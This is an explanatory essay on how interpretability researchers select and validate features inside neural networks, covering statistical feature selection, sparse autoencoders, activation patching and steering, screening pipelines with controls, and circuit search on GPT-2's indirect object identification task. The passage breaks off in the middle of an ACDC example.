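# Selecting and Locating Reliable Features Inside Neural Networks

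## What it means to select features inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network turn an input into an output. A researcher in this field usually starts with a concept or a behaviour and looks for the parts that represent the concept or produce the behaviour. There are thousands to millions of candidates, and most of them are irrelevant. Choosing among them is a selection problem, a kind of problem statisticians had studied for decades before large language models existed. Much of their vocabulary and several of their warnings also apply to neural networks.

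### Selection among variables

In statistics, feature selection means choosing a subset of the measured variables to keep. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give the example of telling cancer patients from healthy ones using between 6,000 and 60,000 gene readings for each of fewer than 100 patients. A smaller set can predict better and cost less to measure, and it may also help the researcher understand the disease. But the best set for prediction may leave out a gene that the researcher would want to know about, because another gene in the set already carries the same information.

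A filter scores each variable separately, without running any predictor, and keeps the top of the list. A common score is the Pearson correlation between a variable Xᵢ and the outcome Y:

R(i) = cov(Xᵢ, Y) / √(var(Xᵢ) · var(Y))

A filter only has to score each of the p variables and sort the scores, so it takes little computation at almost any scale. Its simplicity also makes it somewhat less prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

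A wrapper evaluates whole sets of variables. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, treat the learning algorithm as a black box. They train a predictor on one candidate set, estimate its accuracy on data outside the training set, then try another set. Since each variable can be included or left out, p variables give 2^p possible sets, which is about a million for 20 variables and a 91-digit number for 300. Guyon and Elisseeff note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Wrappers therefore use search methods that try only some of the sets. Forward selection starts from the empty set and adds whichever variable helps most at each step. Backward elimination starts from the full set and drops the least useful variable at each step. Both are greedy, meaning that they never undo an earlier step.

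An embedded method selects features during training. Its objective has one term for fit and another that penalises the use of variables, and the optimiser pushes the weights of unneeded variables to zero. A common penalty is L1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A small example shows why the choice of method matters. It has two binary inputs, a and b, whose four combinations are equally likely. The output y is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

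| a | b | y = a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the XOR truth table, a and y both equal 1 in one row out of four, so the average of a·y is 1/4. The averages of a and y are each 1/2, so their product is also 1/4. The covariance of a and y is the difference between these two values, which is zero, and by symmetry the covariance of b and y is zero too. A score that detects nonlinear relations would not help, because y is 1 half the time whatever the value of a. A filter therefore gives both inputs the same score as pure noise and discards them. A wrapper that tests the two inputs together, with a predictor flexible enough to represent XOR (a linear one is not), reaches 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for either input alone, and keeps both.

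Whether a wrapper ever tries the pair depends on its search. Kohavi and John ran greedy forward selection with ID3, an algorithm that builds decision trees. Average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.7% on eight real datasets but fell from 86.1% to 76.5% on six artificial ones, five of which involve interactions among variables. On some of the artificial datasets, the search selected no variables because no single addition improved accuracy. Backward elimination would do better on XOR, since it starts with both inputs and accuracy collapses when it removes either, but every early step requires training on nearly the full set of variables. The results on real datasets suggest that ordinary data seldom look like XOR, though eight modest datasets from the 1990s are weak evidence about language models.

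Kohavi and John also built a version with five inputs, in which X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and y = X₁ XOR X₂. They call X₁ strongly relevant because it is indispensable, and X₂ and X₄ weakly relevant because a predictor needs one of them but not both. The sets {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄} predict y equally well, however much data is collected, so both are correct selections.

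### Units inside a language model

Inside a network, the candidates are parts of the model, called units, rather than measured variables. A unit is anything in the model that a researcher can single out and score. The outcome is either whether a concept is present in the text or some measure of what the model writes.

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. The activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, make up the residual stream, a running state that each layer updates using attention and a multilayer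 perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from earlier positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP works on one position at a time, and its individual coordinates are called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this is a left-facing curve". Neurons would be convenient units to select if each responded to only one feature. Some neurons in image models do, but this seems to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing for many different unrelated features.

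The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with n. If most features are absent most of the time, the network can use these nearly perpendicular directions with only a little interference between them.

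Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. So when one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 even if the neighbour is absent. Any neuron lined up with one of the two axes will also respond to several features at once. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks. They also had trouble defining "feature", and settled loosely on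 a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, which they admitted is slightly circular.

If superposition holds, the useful units are directions, and someone has to find them first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to do so. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. Each entry in the list is a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent i is active:

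fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned number, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions dᵢ and a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty again, now applied to the latents' strengths, and λ sets the penalty per unit of activity. Including the length ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would not reduce the number of latents used.

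The three dictionaries held roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The latents did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

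An SAE resembles an embedded method in that its penalty picks a handful of latents for each token, but it picks them for reconstruction. The loss doesn't depend on the concept the researcher is studying, such as Rome or refusals, so the researcher still has to find the relevant latents among millions. A low loss also doesn't show whether the latents match the model's own variables. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats that as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity.

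Often a single unit is not enough, so researchers look for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Algorithms can now search for circuits automatically. In much of this work, researchers claim only that the subset is sufficient for the behaviour, usually without establishing whether it is the smallest such subset.

### Ablation, patching and steering

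Testing a short list of genes requires slow laboratory work, which is why Guyon and Elisseeff set aside the validation of drug leads. Testing a unit in a neural network is faster, because a researcher can overwrite it and run the model again. Interpretability has three main ways of doing this, and all three can be illustrated with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome".

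Ablation removes a unit's contribution by replacing its activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. The researcher then checks whether "Rome" becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, since zero is not a special activation value. An activation partway through this prompt may hold the information that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Either replacement removes all of this, so a drop in the probability of "Rome" doesn't show which piece the model needed.

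Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved value from the Louvre run. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the activation there carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where that information is. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so language and sentence form stay fixed. To find where the model stores the language instead, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro". Patching only reveals components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so a component that does the same work for any landmark will not show up, however much the answer depends on it.

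The direction of the copy also matters. The run that shows the behaviour is called clean, and the other is called corrupted. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the behaviour needs both units A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either unit is enough, restoring one works and corrupting one has no effect. Causal tests that take one unit at a time therefore have a milder form of the problem that filters have with XOR. Real models do contain units that can substitute for each other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that start doing a task when another head is disrupted, and cite an estimate that the backup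 compensates for about 70% of the loss. On that estimate, the original head looks less than a third as important as it is.

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is the direction of interest and α is a chosen strength, and the researcher then reads what the model writes. On the Colosseum prompt, one could add the direction of a latent for Paris and see whether "Paris" overtakes "Rome". Templeton and colleagues steered with a latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. That setting is far above anything the model reaches without steering, so the result is better evidence of what the direction can do than of its ordinary role.

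### Four claims behind the word "reliable"

Suppose a researcher ends up with one latent labeled "Rome". Calling the latent reliable could mean that it reappears when the work is repeated, that it predicts when a text is about Rome, that the model uses it, or that the label still fits on text the researcher did not look at when choosing it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar division for SAEs, and one of their four outcomes is success on a practical task.

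To check whether a feature recurs, a researcher can train a second SAE from a different random start, or repeat the selection on another sample of text. Guyon and Elisseeff likewise advised anyone who wants a stable selection of ordinary variables to redo the analysis on several resamples of the data. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence does not validate a feature's meaning. A quirk of the training method or of the text can recur just as regularly as a real feature.

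A latent that predicts a concept should fire only when the concept is present, and it should not miss cases where the concept appears. Templeton and colleagues tested the first condition by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked latents on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations almost always matched the concept. Weak ones were less reliable. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. They found the second condition harder to measure because doing so requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

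The label is a further claim because it also covers cases nobody has examined. For example, one latent fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code. "Typo" would have been a natural label, but the latent did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose. "Typo in code" fitted that result and further tests in C and Scheme, but the latent also fired on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function. The researchers settled on "a broad variety of errors in code" and added that the latent probably does not cover all such errors. Each earlier label had fitted every example tested until then.

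Whether the model uses the latent is a separate question, because a network can hold information that plays no part in its answer. Lincroft and colleagues separate techniques that read activations, which show what a model represents, from techniques that change them, which show what it uses. The logit lens, a reading technique, takes an activation from the middle of the model and converts it into tokens as if it came from the last layer. Applied at layer 20 to "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. This shows that the information is present at that layer, but later layers may overwrite it or never use it.

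Changing an activation gives stronger evidence that the model uses a feature, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case from Makelov and colleagues, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks the landmark, 1 for the Louvre and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would push the answer towards "Paris", but it is 0 on both prompts. The Louvre activation is therefore (1, 0) and the Colosseum activation (−1, 0). Patching only along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, changes the Colosseum activation's component in that direction from −1/√2 to the Louvre's 1/√2. This adds (1, 1) to the activation, giving (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active and moves the answer towards "Paris", even though the model was not using that coordinate on either original prompt. Conversely, changing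 a unit that the model does use can have no effect if another unit compensates, as the backup heads do.

Researchers differ in how they respond to these difficulties. Many screen all the units with a score that takes little compute, then run causal tests on the units that pass. Others search over whole sets of components because they think behaviour comes from combinations. Some take a more statistical approach, treating each selected unit as a hypothesis and asking for a stated limit on the expected share of false positives. Sceptics doubt that there is one right set of features to find, and pragmatists would judge a feature by what people can do with it. Four questions of evidence recur in these debates: whether a low-compute first screen keeps the units that matter, whether a circuit found on one dataset holds up on new data and in other settings, whether passing the usual tests shows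 that a feature's label is right, and whether a feature keeps its meaning when the context changes.

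## The case for screening units cheaply and then testing them causally

Suppose a researcher has an SAE with 16,384 latents and wants to know which of them affect a model's answers to 200 prompts. Ablating every latent on every prompt takes 16,384 × 200 = 3,276,800 runs of the model. If a quicker score first cuts the list to 300 latents, the same test takes 60,000 runs. At ten runs a second, that is 100 minutes instead of nearly four days. Collecting the data for the score takes only 200 more runs, because running each prompt once gives the activations of all the latents. Screening saves even more runs if the researcher also varies the steering strength or the token position, because each variation multiplies the number of causal tests.

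Screening is worthwhile only if most of the latents it discards are irrelevant, and there is good reason to expect this. Usually only a tiny share of an SAE's latents is active on any one token, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so a researcher can skip the test for any latent that is inactive on all 200 prompts.

Screening units before testing them causally saves compute, and it also gives stronger evidence, because a screening score and a causal test make different mistakes. A unit that passes both is therefore more credible than one that passes only one. A latent can predict a concept well even if the model doesn't use it, and ablation will reveal that. Interventions can also mislead, since pushing hard enough along almost any direction disrupts a model's output, and a researcher who tests thousands of latents will find some large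 effects that have nothing to do with the concept. An effect is less likely to be one of these if the latent also tracks the concept in ordinary text, or if the effect is larger than those of randomly chosen latents.

### Ranking neurons before SAEs

Researchers were screening neurons this way before SAEs became common. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi et al., 2019) trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. It then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) used greedy forward selection to build small sets of activation coordinates that together predicted a grammatical property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) limited the probe to a few neurons, sometimes only one,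 to see how localized features are in the model.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2022) criticizes researchers for usually using the same probe to produce such rankings and to score them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that probe P reaches 90% accuracy on its own top ten neurons and probe Q reaches 80% on its own top ten. If P reaches 93% when retrained on Q's ten neurons, then Q had the better ranking and P is the better classifier. Separating the quality of a ranking from the quality of a probe therefore requires trying each probe on each ranking. The paper also objects that probes measure what a network encodes, which may differ from what it uses. Current pipelines end with an intervention to address this second objection.

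### The stages of a modern pipeline

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for social scientists who want to vary one property of a text and measure how readers respond. One of their datasets contains public comments from California city council meetings, each labeled as civil or not. They looked for latents related to civility in three language models, using dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 latents.

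They first drop latents that fire on more than 1% of the training data or more than 70% of the texts under study, along with any whose activation never varies. A latent that fires on almost every text can't separate civil comments from uncivil ones very well, at least by whether it fires. They also drop latents whose published descriptions mention punctuation, code or similar formatting.

The right limit depends on how common the concept is. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, needed the opposite rule, because a latent for Thai ought to fire on much of any Thai text. They kept only latents active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. To measure how specific a latent is, they took its firing rate in each of 15 languages and divided by the sum of the 15 rates,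 which gives shares pₖ that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of a latent's firing rates across 15 languages is 0 if it fires in only one language and ln 15, about 2.71, if it fires equally in all of them. Requiring that no other language reach half of the highest rate left 540 of about two million latents in Llama 3.2 1B. A ceiling of 1% would probably have removed many of those 540.

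After the firing-rate limits comes a contrast score, which compares a latent's activity on texts with and without the concept. Feldman and colleagues first standardise each latent's activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With Zⱼ as the standardised activation of latent j, and Y equal to 1 for civil comments and 0 for uncivil ones, the score is

Δⱼ = | E[Zⱼ | Y = 1] − E[Zⱼ | Y = 0] |

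where E means the average. If a latent's raw activation averages 0.9 on civil comments and 0.3 on uncivil ones, with a standard deviation of 1.2, its score is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Without the standardisation, latents that happen to have large activations would crowd out the others. The researchers keep the k highest scores and repeat the analysis with k set to 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256.

A contrast score is computed for each latent separately, so two near-duplicates will both score well. To choose among the latents that pass this screen, Feldman and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from all k latents together, with an L1 penalty to remove redundant ones. The weights depend on how many latents are in the regression, so they rank each latent by its median rank across fits with different k. A latent that stays near the top for every k is a safer choice than one that ranks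 first for only one k.

They then read the latents' published descriptions and choose by hand the ones that fit the concept. This keeps the experiment relevant to the question, but it relies on the researcher's judgement, so two people could easily choose different latents.

Only now do they intervene. They steer along the latent's direction d, with a strength scaled to the length of the activation a:

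a′ = a + α‖a‖d

In one example, a resident speaks in favour of banning leaf blowers and the model replies as a council member. Without steering (α = 0), the reply is warm and supportive. When the researchers steer with a latent described as "insults" at α = 0.5, the reply accuses the resident of "failed attempts at relevance". They score each latent on how steadily the concept grows with α and on whether the text stays coherent, then multiply the two scores. Latents from the middle layers scored highest. In Gemma 2 9B, the average was 1.16 at layer 9, 4.20 at layer 20 and 2.25 at layer 31.

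Two further safeguards reduce the risk of chance findings. The first is to confirm a latent on data that wasn't used to choose it. Even if all 16,384 latents were unrelated to a concept, the largest contrast would typically be about four standard errors from zero, because there are so many latents. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, split a million simulated events into five separate parts: 75% to train the SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate latents, 6% to validate them and 2% for the interventions.

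The other safeguard is a set of matched controls. Removing a latent that fires often will usually change more outputs than removing a rare one, whatever the two represent. So Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compare each effect T with the effects of removing 20 other latents that fire about equally often:

z = (T − mean of the control effects) / (standard deviation of the control effects)

The researchers call the latent causal only if z is at least 2 and the effect exceeds a fixed minimum. The minimum matters because if the 20 controls have almost identical, negligible effects, their standard deviation is tiny, and a slightly larger but still negligible effect could reach z = 2. They fixed each rule before looking at the held-out results, so they could not adjust a threshold to keep a latent they favoured.

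### Latents that predict wrong answers

This kind of pipeline can overturn a finding that looked solid at an earlier stage. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) asked whether latents that predict a model's mistakes also help cause them. They tested two small Google models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer's letter minus the highest logit among the wrong answers' letters.

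Classifiers that read the latents at the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well whether the answer would be right or wrong, with an average AUROC of 0.715. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

But a latent may predict errors because it responds to the layout of the question. The researchers therefore presented the questions in three layouts and several answer orders. They gave each latent four scores for how much its activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the layout, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. They converted each score to a percentile among the latents tested in that setting and used the highest of the four as the latent's artifact risk.

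| Stage | Rule | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Weights in probes for errors, confidence and uncertainty, combined across datasets | 81,304 |
| Eligibility | Artifact risk of at most 0.80, evidence from at least two datasets, limits on firing rate and on changes of sign | 2,205 |
| Shortlist | Highest remaining scores after penalties | 300 |
| Logit attribution | Direction points strongly enough towards the right or the wrong answer | 55 |

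Artifact risk is measured only relative to the other latents in a setting, so on each score a fifth of them will exceed 0.80 and the rest will pass, regardless of how contaminated the latents are overall. Of the final 55 units, 26 still carried a tag for a possible artifact or a semantic pattern.

The last screen needs some explanation. Let A be a latent's activation, d its direction, and u the vector that the model's final step uses to score an answer letter. The latent's direct contribution to the margin is

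C = A · d·(u_correct − u_wrong)

A latent can be active mainly on wrong answers and still have C close to zero. Such a latent predicts errors but doesn't push directly towards any letter. The formula omits the latent's effects through later layers, so screening with it can also reject a latent that matters because of those effects.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then tested the 55 units on held-out questions by setting each latent to zero, setting it to its mean, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. When they edited these latents at the tokens of the question or the options, the average absolute change in the margin was 0.187, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active latents. At the last token of the prompt, the random latents had the larger effect, 0.237 against 0.154.

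Few of the 41,280 edits to questions and options changed whether an answer was right: 35 corrected a wrong answer and 36 made a right answer wrong. The selected latents corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers and the random ones 0.058%, and the interval for this difference excludes zero. But each pairing of a latent with a prompt was tested with five versions of the edit, so it could count up to five times. The selected latents' 35 corrections came from 14 of 8,256 pairings, while the random latents' 8 corrections came from 8 of 5,709. Counting each pairing once, the rates are 0.17% for the selected latents and 0.14% for the random ones, so the advantage looks much smaller.

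The controls were not exactly matched on firing rate or edit size. Adjusting for these and other differences reduced the advantage in margin movement from 0.041 to 0.021, with an interval that included zero. Only the edits to the answer options kept a clear advantage. The direction of the effects also varied with layout and answer order.

These results support the final stage of the pipeline more than the earlier ones. If the researchers had stopped at prediction, they could have presented their top latents as the source of the model's errors, which the interventions show would have been wrong. But the screens were also supposed to produce a shortlist with a high share of causally important latents, and the 55 latents that passed, out of 81,304, did only slightly better than latents picked at random.

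Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, another method for finding latents that predict wrong answers. The HalluSAE latents moved the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as the latents their own method selected. But the median HalluSAE latent was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for their own latents. Nearly all of the HalluSAE latents failed the artifact test, and they did not correct answers at a detectably higher rate. A large effect on the logits is easy to mistake for a cause of errors unless it is compared with the effect of latents that have a similar firing rate.

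### A "sadness" latent that produced boredom

Prose has no single correct answer to measure against, unlike a multiple-choice question. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) looked for latents that make a model write with a particular emotion. They used a three-stage pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with a dictionary of 131,072 latents.

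They first use the logit lens to list the 25 tokens that each latent's direction promotes most. A language model then rates from 1 to 10 how well those tokens fit the emotion. Finally, they steer with the best candidates while the model writes a scene, and five language models each choose the scene's main emotion from a list of 12. At least three must agree. One search takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

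In Gemma, one candidate for sadness received a rating of 10 for its tokens, but steering with it at strengths of 400 and 800 produced scenes that the judges labelled boredom. The label changed to sadness only at 1,200. Presa and de Oliveira repeated the rating with instructions to mark down candidates whose tokens leaned towards boredom, and found a different latent that produced sadness at all four strengths from 200 to 1,200. In Llama, a latent that promotes "comedy" and "comedian" also scored 10 but led to embarrassment in two samples out of three. A list of tokens shows what a direction promotes at the output, but the scene that follows depends on everything the model does with that direction over many words.

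Screening can also miss latents that produce the target emotion. One Llama latent that promotes "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact" was rated only 7, but the judges chose awe for all three of its samples. A stricter cut-off would have removed it. Presa and de Oliveira had concluded that safety training prevented Llama from expressing confusion, because their best candidate never produced it. That candidate ranked first because it was active in the scenes about confusion, but it promotes "street", "city" and "sidewalk". A search of the whole dictionary by promoted tokens found another latent that produced confusion in all three samples.

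The random controls revealed a mistake by the judges. Steering Llama with an arbitrary latent made the text incoherent, and the panel labelled six of seven samples "confusion". Any latent that damages the output could therefore have entered the catalogue as a confusion latent. This leaves some doubt about the successful confusion latent, because its result also depends on the panel's verdict, although its tokens do fit the label.

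The full rule for accepting a latent requires the target emotion to appear in at least four of seven samples and no other emotion to appear in two or more, but every entry in the main Gemma catalogue is based on only two samples at a given strength. All the judges are language models. Steering also shows what a direction can do, not what it ordinarily does, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

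### Validated and causal as separate verdicts

The neutrino study has much more reliable ground truth. IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, records flashes of light from passing particles. PolarBERT, a model trained on simulated IceCube data, compresses each event into 256 numbers, and a small output network, or head, predicts the direction the neutrino came from using those numbers. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the same numbers. The simulation records each event's true direction and detector readings, so they could test a label such as "bright event" against measured quantities.

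The researchers give each latent one of three statuses. A candidate is associated with a concept in the discovery data. A validated latent keeps that association on new events, even after the researchers match events on properties that could otherwise explain it, such as total light and the number of recorded pulses. A causal latent is a validated latent that, when removed or altered, changes a particular head's output more than the controls do.

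Very few latents reached the second status. The best of them fires on bright, low-noise events and separated them from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91 on new data and 0.79 in the strictest matched comparison. This label is well supported by the usual standards of interpretability work.

The direction head does not use the latent. Setting the latent to zero raised the error in the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the controls. Writing its usual value for clean events into noisy ones had no effect either. Replacing all 256 numbers with their averages, however, moved the prediction by about 56 degrees.

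The researchers then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to estimate how large the direction error would be. This time, zeroing the latent multiplied one plus the predicted error by about 1.36, so a prediction of 9 degrees would become 12.6. Both results held in all four SAEs that the researchers trained from different random starts. The latent's activations were identical in the two tests, but it had a causal effect on only the second head, so a claim that a unit matters is incomplete without the output it matters for.

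Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues regard the second head as a positive control, since brightness and noise are expected to affect reconstruction accuracy. The result for that head shows that their interventions can detect a causal latent, which makes the null result for the direction head more convincing. Simulated physics is a favourable case, though, because few concepts in language come with measured quantities on which to match examples.

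One other latent affects the direction error, but a pipeline that ran causal tests only on validated latents would never have tested it. Its average activation rises with the total light in an event, but it fires on so many kinds of event that it failed the matched comparisons, so the researchers did not count it as validated. When they intervened on it anyway, setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15.0 degrees on bright, clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim, clean ones. Raising it above its natural value also did harm.

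## The case for searching over sets of components to find circuits

The screen in the neutrino study rejected a latent that the direction head relied on. Researchers who search for circuits think such pipelines have a deeper fault, because they test units one at a time while a model's behaviour comes from units working together. Even the causal stage tests units singly, so it would discard two attention heads that can stand in for each other. On this view, researchers should evaluate whole sets of units with a wrapper method, using the trained network as the predictor. They would run the network with only one set intact and check whether the behaviour survives.

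GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model used in much of this research, has about 32,000 connections between its components. Those connections have 2^32,000 possible subsets, a number with more than 9,600 digits. Researchers therefore need a standard for what makes a set good and a search that tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

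*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria while studying how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has since become a standard test case. The paper measures success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. It averages 3.56 in the full model.

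Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Another group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this information to turn the name mover heads' attention away from John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. To run the circuit alone, they replaced every other head's activation with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice. They left all the MLPs in place, so the selection covers only attention heads.

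Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) the average for the full model. Faithfulness asks for a small gap between them:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out part of what the model uses. Suppose that head A and head B can each produce the answer alone. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but anyone who took it for the whole mechanism would expect the behaviour to disappear without A, and it would not. Completeness therefore removes the same subset K from both the circuit and the model, and compares what remains:

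|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

C∖K means C without K. If C and K are both {A}, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still produces the answer through B, so the difference is large. For a complete circuit, the difference is small for every K.

Real models have this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over, so they added eight backup heads to the circuit. The 26 heads in the circuit have about 67 million subsets K, too many to test them all, so they sampled. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads left only a small gap between the circuit and the model. But a greedy search for the worst subset found one with a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference, so the circuit is not complete.

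They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads and without two heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen it. But it was the worse explanation, because randomly removing components quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Minimality guards against padding. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the other heads for which removing v makes a large difference:

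|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K accounts for redundancy. If A and B are redundant, removing A has no effect while B is present, but it does once B has been removed. Every head in the circuit passed with an effect of at least 1% of 3.56. This is a low threshold, and Wang and colleagues say that some heads contribute little.

### ACDC removes connections one at a time

Finding that circuit took a long series of manual patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated these experiments with ACDC, a form of backward elimination that works on edges. An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. Patching an edge gives its receiver the sender's value from a corrupted prompt, while the sender's other receivers still get the clean value.

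ACDC judges a set of edges by how far the model's predictions move when only those edges carry clean values. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model G and the reduced model H:

D(G‖H) = Σₜ p_G(t) ln( p_G(t) / p_H(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t that could come next, and D is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. The search has four steps:

1. Start with every edge in place, and sort the components from the output back to the input.
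2. At each component, go through the incoming edges, from senders in later layers to senders in earlier ones.
3. Patch the edge e while keeping all earlier deletions in force, and compute the new divergence, averaged over the prompts.
4. If D(G‖H∖e) − D(G‖H) is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.

In an invented example with the same two heads, the model chooses between two names and gives the right one a probability of 0.9 if A or B carries its clean value, and 0.5 if neither does. The threshold τ is 0.05. If ACDC tries removing B first, the probability stays at 0.9 and the divergence at zero, so it removes B. Removing A as well would lower the probability to 0.5 and raise the divergence to 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37, so it keeps A. In the opposite order, it removes A and keeps B. Either order gives a circuit that is perfectly faithful but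 incomplete.

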